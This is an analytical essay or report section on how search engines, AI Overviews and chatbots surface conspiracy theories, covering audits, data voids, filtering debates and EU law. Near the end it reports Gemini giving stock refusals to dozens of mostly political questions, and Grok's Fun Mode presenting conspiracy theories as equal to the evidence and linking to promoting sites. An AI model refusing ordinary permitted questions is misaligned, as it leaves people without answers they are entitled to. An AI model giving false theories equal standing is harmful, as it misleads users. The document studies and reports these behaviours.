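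About 10% of the results for "Baerbock Weltwirtschaftsforum" supported the theory, compared with 47% for the misspelled "Bearbock Weltwirtschaftsforum", the highest share of the eight queries. The language, subject and dates were the same, so the misspelling almost certainly caused the difference. Newspapers spell the name correctly, which leaves the misspelled version as a data void. Anyone who mistyped the name could have been shown many results supporting the theory. The queries chosen for the 2021 audit could not reveal this kind of incidental exposure.

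These searches began less than three months after the audit's May wave, in which Google had returned almost no conspiracy-promoting results. They were in a different language, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Von Nordheim and colleagues searched in German for better-known theories that same summer and found confirming links in only 8% of their results for Germany. The Baerbock theory was new, and few people had refuted it yet.

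A more recent test also found that Google handles newer theories less well. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), who work with the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, collected Google's first page of results for a week in January 2026. They compared chemtrails, a theory from the 1990s, with a newer theory about "15-minute cities". Urban planners use that term for neighbourhoods where people can meet most daily needs within 15 minutes of home, but believers think a global elite plans to use them to monitor and control residents.

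For each subject, the researchers used online forums and Google Trends to write general queries, such as "15-minute cities", and conspiratorial ones, such as "15 minute city segregation". They examined both the ordinary links and AI Overviews, the AI-written answers Google places above its links for some queries.

The AI Overviews for conspiratorial queries differed noticeably from those for general ones. Most debunked the theory, but often just called it misinformation without giving reasons. Those on chemtrails rarely mentioned the theory. Of those on 15-minute cities, 12.5% presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Google replied that AI Overviews, like traditional search, aim to match web content to the words in a query, and that the vast majority are accurate. This matching helps explain the problem, since a query in believers' language will tend to match believers'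 pages.

The 12.5% figure needs some caution because the example Kasianenko and colleagues give is fairly mild. In it, an answer to a query about "control" says that critics worry about surveillance. Readers may disagree about whether this legitimises a conspiracy theory or just reports that some people object to the idea.

The conspiratorial queries also brought up ordinary links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories, although the researchers' summary gives no percentage. In an earlier stage of the project, which covered only chemtrails, the wording made less difference. Bruns (2025), in *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations*, reports that the links varied with the theme of the query but not with whether the query supported the theory. Most links led to reputable sources, and an occasional one led to a conspiracist page.

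Rönnback and colleagues likewise found that the wording of a query affected Google's results less than those of some competitors. When they phrased queries on LGBTIQ+ topics negatively, the share of conspiracy-related sites rose from 1% to 6% on Yandex and from 2% to 5% on Mojeek, but Google and Bing showed no comparable rise. Their method left out YouTube and Facebook, so it would have missed the kind of link that Kasianenko and colleagues found.

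All this makes Google's good showing in 2021 look narrower, though not wrong. The audit's six queries were short English phrases about subjects that had been famous for years or, in QAnon's case, widely covered in the news. Kasianenko and colleagues say that Google demoted problematic results about chemtrails after researchers criticised it in 2015. If Google usually acts after a theory has attracted criticism, the audit tested it mostly on theories it had already had time to deal with. A new theory, or an old one in believers' own words, is a harder test. Google can also return confirming links for an old, famous theory: von Nordheim and colleagues found that an average of 30% of its links for the theory that reptilian creatures secretly rule the world were confirming, though none were in Australia.

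Short queries may also be a less realistic test than they were in 2021. Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for the Truth?*, argue that AI Overviews encourage people to type longer, more conversational queries, which are more likely to reveal what they already believe. Repeating the 2021 audit would miss much of this because it kept only organic results, which exclude AI Overviews. Even if it included them, an answer that gave both sides equal room would count as "mentions" and leave Google's conspiracy-promoting share at zero.

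## Whether search engines should keep conspiracy theories out of their top results

Urman and colleagues think search engines should keep conspiracy-promoting pages out of their top results. Their argument has four premises:

1. People trust search results.
2. Most engines put conspiracy-promoting pages on the first page, even for people who search for a broader subject such as "illuminati".
3. Seeing such pages can create a belief in a conspiracy theory or strengthen an existing one.
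4. Google's results show that an engine can nearly eliminate the problem.

They conclude that the other engines should follow Google's example, and that both the companies and outside auditors should check the results.

Their one technical proposal is a filter that lowers the ranking of websites known for promoting conspiracy theories. This fits their finding that a page's stance depended heavily on its type of source. They doubt that the filter would work in the long run but don't say why. One likely reason is that a site can move to a new address. Another is that a filter for whole sites can't separate the conspiracy-promoting pages on YouTube or Facebook from the many harmless ones. Ciarán O'Connor of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London organisation that works against extremism, told Input that search engines should not link to social media at all for keywords with a proven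 connection to conspiracy theories. That would remove the conspiracy-promoting pages on social media from those results, but also the videos that debunk the theories.

### Trust and accidental exposure

Williams and Carley (2025) note in *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines* that annual global surveys since 2016 have consistently supported the premise that people trust search engines. But trusting a search engine is different from believing every page it links to. Someone can trust Bing to find the Flat Earth Society's website without believing that the Earth is flat.

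It is harder to say how often people come across conspiracy theories by accident, because the audit recorded what engines returned, not what real people searched for. In *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) drew two samples from Bing's own records, with 12.6 billion results pages from summer 2022 and 1.1 billion from spring 2023. They checked the links against ratings from NewsGuard, which scores the reliability of news sites. Only 1.4% of results in the 2022 sample and 0.9% in the 2023 sample led to unreliable sites.

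Most visits to those sites came from people who were looking for them. Searches that named an unreliable site, such as "breitbart", were less than 2% of all searches but led to 82% of visits to unreliable sites. Greene and colleagues conclude that ranking such sites even lower would hardly change how many people visit them. They also criticise earlier research for using only queries about conspiracy theories or misinformation, which can't show how common the problem is across all searches. That criticism applies to the 2021 audit if readers take its percentages as a measure of what the average user sees.

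The Bing study gives stronger evidence that people rarely visit unreliable sites by accident than that they rarely see them by accident. In the 2022 sample, searches that named an unreliable site accounted for only 15% of the times such a site appeared. (The paper's text gives 47% for that sample, but its table gives 15%, which fits the other figures.) Unreliable sites appeared about 176 million times in three months (1.4% of 12.6 billion), so roughly 150 million of those appearances were in searches that didn't name one, though few of the people who saw them clicked.

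NewsGuard also rates whole sites, so the study would have missed a flat-earth video on YouTube. And if Bing was already ranking many unreliable sites low by 2022, the percentages were small partly because that ranking worked. Microsoft funded the research and employed four of the seven authors, but it had no right to approve the paper before publication.

### Whether searching changes what people believe

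Urman and colleagues rely on other people's research for the claim that exposure to conspiracy theories can lead to belief in them. They cite a survey of students at the University of Jordan in which those who knew less about COVID-19 were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about it. That is only a correlation, and it does not involve search. They also accept that society as a whole is unlikely to adopt conspiracy theories, which mainly affect people already inclined to believe them.

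*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) later provided better evidence, from five experiments on whether searching helps people recognise false news. In the first, Americans judged articles published within the previous 48 hours, and six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. The researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before answering. This made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false article true, a relative increase of 19%.

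The next three experiments found increases of 18% to 22%. In one of these, the same people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false. The effect was about as large three to six months after publication, when fact-checkers had had time to respond.

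In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded what Google showed each participant. Searching increased belief in false articles among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This fits the argument for filtering results, but Aslett and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the unreliable sites caused the belief. Participants chose their own search words, so people who search carelessly may both get worse results and be easier to convince.

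The wording of a search made a large difference to whether unreliable sites appeared. When people pasted in a false article's headline or address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included "famine" but not the full phrase never returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those with the full phrase did. Like the misspelling "Bearbock", the phrase led people into a data void.

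These experiments don't quite test the situation that worries Urman and her co-authors. The participants had already read a false article and were deciding whether to believe it, but someone who searches for "illuminati" out of curiosity may have no claim in mind. Searching also increased belief in true articles, especially those from low-quality sources, so part of the effect may be that people generally tend to find confirmation for whatever they look up.

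Smaller studies have mixed results. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching for information about them, and searching lowered their ratings. *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023) reports that searching helped students confirm true stories more than it helped them reject false ones, though the researchers warn that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect on false news. The COVID-19 result may differ from Aslett's because the participants distrusted the videos before they searched.

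Unreliable results probably strengthen a false belief in someone who is already considering it, but none of these experiments shows that seeing a single page in passing creates a new belief. Urman and colleagues suggest that one conspiracy-promoting result may be enough to reinforce a believer's views, which is plausible but untested.

The fifth experiment also weakens the premise about Google. It used site ratings from August 2021, a few months after the audit found almost no conspiracy-promoting results on Google. Yet 38% of participants who searched Google about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site, though in some cases the result was the article itself. The people most at risk may be typing queries very different from the audit's, and a list of banned websites would help them only if it included the obscure sites that use the same phrases they type. *Query Smarter, Trust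 Better?* (2025) explores search pages designed to help people write better queries, a remedy that doesn't require anyone to decide which sites are bad.

### Who decides what counts as a conspiracy theory

Urman and colleagues question their own assumption that search engines ought to limit people's access to misleading or harmful information. Drawing on Helberger's *On the democratic role of news recommenders* (2019), they write that whether search engines should do this depends on which model of democracy a society follows. Liberal democracy puts people's own preferences first, so it conflicts with a search engine that overrides those preferences for people's own good. Participatory democracy, which relies on citizens taking an active part in public life, may justify more paternalism, but someone would still have to decide which views to exclude.

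Who decides what counts as a conspiracy theory matters more in a state that isn't democratic. A government could call allegations of vote-rigging a conspiracy theory and have search engines keep them out of the top results, even if they were true. The audit's dictionary definitions would not prevent this, since they also cover true theories.

Urman and her co-authors mention an alternative for liberal democracies, proposed by Harambam, a scholar of conspiracy culture, in which citizens use platforms to deliberate together about the quality of information. They give it only part of a sentence and don't explain how it would work. Citizens could hardly assess every page in a search index, but they might agree on general rules for ranking or settle a few disputed cases. This would give the rules more legitimacy than a company's private decision, though citizens can also be wrong.

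Urman and her co-authors never answer the objection. They raise it at the end of the discussion, then recommend in the conclusion that other engines follow Google. A partial answer is that an engine has to put some page first, so it can't avoid judging pages, and that ranking a page lower is much milder than removing it. The liberal objection is also strongest when someone searches for a conspiracy website by name, because ranking the site low would go against a clear request. It is much weaker for "9/11" or "illuminati", where the searcher has expressed no wish to read conspiracy theories. An engine could therefore rank such sites low for broad subjects and still return them to people who search for them by name. This would not affect most visits in the Bing study, but it would reduce the accidental exposure that Urman and her co-authors worry about most.

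It is still unclear who should decide which pages to keep out. The audit's trained coders sometimes disagreed about a page's stance, even though most of the theories they studied were famous. A search company would also have to judge pages about new theories while the facts were still in dispute.

### How companies and users reacted

The magazine Input asked all five companies about the findings. Microsoft said it had reviewed the case and "taken action in line with our policies to help protect our customers", but gave no details. Google met the researchers by video but would not tell Input how it keeps conspiracy-promoting links out of its results, and pointed to a blog post instead. DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and Yandex didn't reply. Bing did better in the later study by Rönnback and colleagues, which is consistent with Microsoft's statement but can't confirm it.

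Many people who replied to Urman's tweet about the results drew the opposite lesson from the one the researchers intended, and said they would switch from Google to Yandex because of Google's "censorship".

Williams and Carley studied this way of thinking on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, an anonymous forum popular with the far right. Users there run informal audits, entering the same query into several engines and recommending the one that returns the most racist, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific results. One user searched for "vaccine injuries" on ten engines and complained that Google returned only fact-checks. Others looked for a particular banned video or manifesto, or counted the non-white people in image results.

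The researchers collected 250,000 mentions of 30 search engines and narrowed them to 1,218 comments from January 2018 to July 2024 that compared at least three engines. They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract each comment's ranking.

| Engine | Comments ranking it best | Comments ranking it worst |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex | 322 | 213 |
| DuckDuckGo | 259 | 324 |
| Bing | 171 | 235 |
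| Google | 139 | 298 |

The counts are approximate. When two people checked a sample of the comments, the model agreed with them about the top choice less often than they agreed with each other. The model's errors may explain part of Yandex's lead over DuckDuckGo, but its lead over Google is probably too large to be explained this way. The comments, which average only 15 a month, also don't show how many readers changed engines.

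The 4chan users broadly agree with the 2021 audit about which engines return the most conspiracy theories, but they see those results as a merit rather than a problem. Publishing such a comparison therefore helps both people who want to avoid this material and people who want to find it. This is a weak reason not to publish, since the people looking for it were already making their own comparisons. Those comparisons do mean that removing conspiracy theories from one engine's results will have little effect on committed believers, who can switch to another engine. Williams and Carley add that people who move to Yandex for conspiracy theories may also get Kremlin propaganda without realising it. A Russian investment fund with close ties to the Kremlin bought Yandex in 2024.

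### What EU law requires

European Union law now limits large search engines' choice in the matter. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, puts extra duties on "very large" search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated Google Search and Bing in April 2023, but not DuckDuckGo, Yahoo or Yandex. The strictest rules therefore apply to Google, which did best in the 2021 audit, but not to the engine that did worst. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo may still change indirectly because they draw on Bing.

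A designated engine must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" its service creates. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists illegal content and harm to minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It does not list conspiracy theories separately. A false story about rigged voting machines could clearly count as a risk to elections, but it is hard to see how a page about the flat earth would qualify. The law also lets companies choose how to reduce a risk, so it doesn't require the filter that Urman and her co-authors propose.

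Researchers can get data, at least in principle. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers who pass a vetting process can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, have a right to data publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

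Internal data on how many people enter each query and which links they open could fill the largest gap in the 2021 audit. To get it, a researcher would first have to show that the project concerns a systemic risk. Researchers can't use the law to get data from engines outside the designated group, so a new audit of Yandex would probably still have to get past its bot detection.

The Commission extended the rules to ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). The company has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it remains unclear how far the duties extend beyond search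 to ordinary chat, where the model may answer without looking anything up.

### When the company's system writes the answer

The case for responsibility is stronger in one respect for chatbots than for search engines. A search company can say that it only links to other people's pages, but an AI company's own system writes the answer.

FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Just Asking Questions*, tested how six chatbots handle conspiracy theories: ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity and Grok-2 Mini, which they also tested in its "Fun Mode". They collected the answers between 30 October and 16 December 2024. The companies have since replaced those models, so the results don't describe today's chatbots.

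The researchers wrote questions that a "casually curious" person might ask after hearing about a theory and wanting to know more. Five of the theories were old, including chemtrails and 9/11, and four were about recent events, such as the claim that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton. Some questions were neutral ("Who killed JFK?") and others assumed that the theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?").

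Perplexity was the most consistent at correcting false claims and pointing to reliable sources. Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly about politics. Grok's Fun Mode often gave a theory and the evidence against it equal weight, and for 9/11 it sent users to websites that promote the conspiracy theory. The wording of the question made surprisingly little difference, as the chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones.

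Chatbots firmly challenged racist theories and those about 9/11 and Barack Obama's birthplace, but were much less firm about the Kennedy assassination or the claim that Donald Trump staged an attempt on his life. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies had built protections for selected topics, perhaps to avoid a public scandal. This is plausible, but they could see only the answers, not how the companies had trained the models.

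The Kennedy case again raises the question of who decides. FitzGerald and her colleagues want chatbots to give firmer answers because people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others. But they also say that the chatbots' unusual openness probably reflects real unanswered questions about the assassination. If so, an answer that admits some uncertainty may be accurate.

They would rather have chatbots recognise conspiratorial ways of asking questions, whatever the subject, than work from a longer list of forbidden topics, since no list can keep up with new theories. They also warn that a refusal may send a curious person to a more permissive chatbot, much as some of Google's critics moved to Yandex.

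Unlike a list of links, a chatbot can also answer a believer's particular arguments. In the 2025 preprint of their study, FitzGerald and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which long conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%. The effect lasted more than two months.
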